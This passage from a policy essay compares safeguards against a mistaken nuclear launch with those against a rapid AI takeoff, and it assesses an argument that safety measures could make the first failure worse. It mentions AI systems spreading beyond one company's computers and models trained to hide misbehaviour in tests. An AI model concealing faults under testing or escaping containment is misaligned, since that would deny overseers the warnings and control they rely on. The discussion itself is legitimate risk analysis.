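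This avoids much of the waste that worried Wildavsky, because a precaution against an imaginary danger lasts only until tests show it is unnecessary. But some dangers are much harder to test. Morone and Woodhouse point out that deliberately melting down a nuclear reactor would show only one of the many ways a meltdown could go. Engineers have learned more from small experiments on parts of the problem.

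Morone and Woodhouse left out military technology. Armed forces can test their sensors and rehearse their procedures, but they cannot safely find out what a president would do if he believed an attack was real. AI developers can test each new model, but nobody can run a small takeoff to see how a large one would go. Reassuring evidence will come slowly in both cases, so strict precautions would have to last longer than they did for recombinant DNA.

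### Could safety measures make the failure bigger?

In *AI Safety*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne argue that some safety measures could do more harm than good. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet off the ground, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. It would be kinder to refuse, because a fall from there would break a few bones, but with the chalk she would climb higher and the fall might kill her.

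Their argument about AI has four premises:

1. A serious failure is certain to happen. They suggest defining this as an event that directly kills at least 10,000 people.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the result is likely to be.
3. Safety measures make AI likely to be more powerful when it first fails.
4. People should not do things that they expect to make matters worse.

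People should therefore not take such measures. Suppose the power of AI doubles every year and the damage from a failure grows with it. A failure in the second year would do four units of damage. If a safety measure postponed the failure to the fifth year, the damage would be 32 units. The measure would reduce the expected damage only if it also lowered the chance of the later failure to below 4/32, or 12.5%.

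The first premise is true if the yearly risk stays constant. A 10% risk each year gives a 99.5% chance of at least one failure in 50 years. But if the risk starts at 10% and halves every year, the chance of ever having a failure is only about 19%. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety can keep improving like this, because safety depends on fallible people and equipment, and improvements get harder as it approaches perfection. They are right that if the yearly risk never fell below some minimum, a failure would eventually become almost certain, provided people kept building more powerful systems.

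People could also stop making AI systems more powerful. Cappelen and colleagues accept that their argument might support restricting hardware or banning some kinds of AI research, so they are not arguing against all prevention. A treaty that limited the power of AI systems would fit their reasoning well.

The second premise is plausible for AI, but only up to a point. The authors concede that if a failure would already be as bad as possible, postponing it would not make it worse and would at least give people some extra years. They leave open how far the argument applies to nuclear weapons. Past experience counts against applying it there, because the world's stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to around 12,000, so an accidental war in 1985 would probably have been worse than one today.

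Whether the third premise holds depends on the safety measure. Fixing an embarrassing fault so that a company can release a stronger model is like giving the climber chalk. A waiting period between models, however, slows the growth in power. Cappelen and colleagues also discuss attaching handles to the rock face. These would help the climber get higher, but she could also grab them as she fell, so they might be a good idea overall.

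A larger first failure can also come with less total harm. Cappelen and colleagues give the example of a terrorist who plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and then a city of 400,000, when only the village can be saved. Saving it makes the first attack 15 times as large, but reduces total deaths from 432,000 to 430,000. They reply that later AI disasters are not certain in the same way, and that a small early one might prevent them. But that would require people to respond well to the warning, which they often don't, and a lesson that others may ignore is a very poor reason to let thousands of people die.

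The argument is still a useful warning about measures that hide small failures without removing their cause. If developers train a model until it stops misbehaving in tests, they may lose the minor incidents that would have shown them a deeper fault. Peter's definition of self-protection suggests a way to check whether a measure is real prevention. For any level of harm, the measure must not increase the chance of an outcome at least that bad. A measure that replaces several small accidents with one enormous one fails this check.

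### What suits each case

The table combines these arguments with the earlier findings about response times and false alarms.

| Effort | When it is most useful | Mistaken nuclear launch | Rapid AI takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevention | The harm is irreversible, there is little time to respond, and people know a cause they can remove | Lower alert levels, more distant submarines | Alignment and security work, limits on the speed of AI research |
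| Contingency planning | People can foresee the decisions but would make them too slowly in a crisis | Delayed launch orders that the president can cancel | Legal powers, reporting rules, agreed thresholds |
| Reaction | It fits within the response window and a false alarm does little harm | Checking whether a warning is real | Pausing a training run or isolating a system before it spreads |
| Resilience | Nobody can foresee the event, or the other efforts may fail | Food supplies, protected communications | Essential services that work without AI or the internet |

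In the nuclear case, most of the effort should go into lowering *c*, because nobody can recall missiles after a launch. Barrett and colleagues estimate that the risk of a mistaken launch would fall by more than 64% if both countries kept their submarines far from each other's coasts, and by slightly less than 50% if they kept alert levels lower half of the time.

The next priority is *e*. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues class a nuclear war that causes a nuclear winter as a *habitat* risk, because it could kill people by making it impossible to grow food. Food reserves would help the survivors, as they would after an asteroid strike or a huge volcanic eruption. Launching missiles a minute sooner would not help with *c* or *e*, and could make a mistake more likely.

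For AI, *g* rises towards 1 as a dangerous system spreads beyond one company's computers. Most of the money for response should therefore go to catching problems early, and much less to a global shutdown.

Some of that early work is probably good value because governments have done so little of it. Choosing a lead agency, requiring developers to report incidents and setting up backup communications cost little compared with delaying AI progress by a year. Prevention deserves most of the money and political effort, but these steps may provide the first, inexpensive halvings of *g*.

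The right division also depends on the speed of the takeoff. If it lasted many years, Wildavsky's approach would become more attractive, because people could learn from several failures. If it lasted months, they would have to rely on what they had done beforehand. Governments can relax precautions if progress turns out to be slow, but they may have no time to add missing ones if it turns out to be fast.
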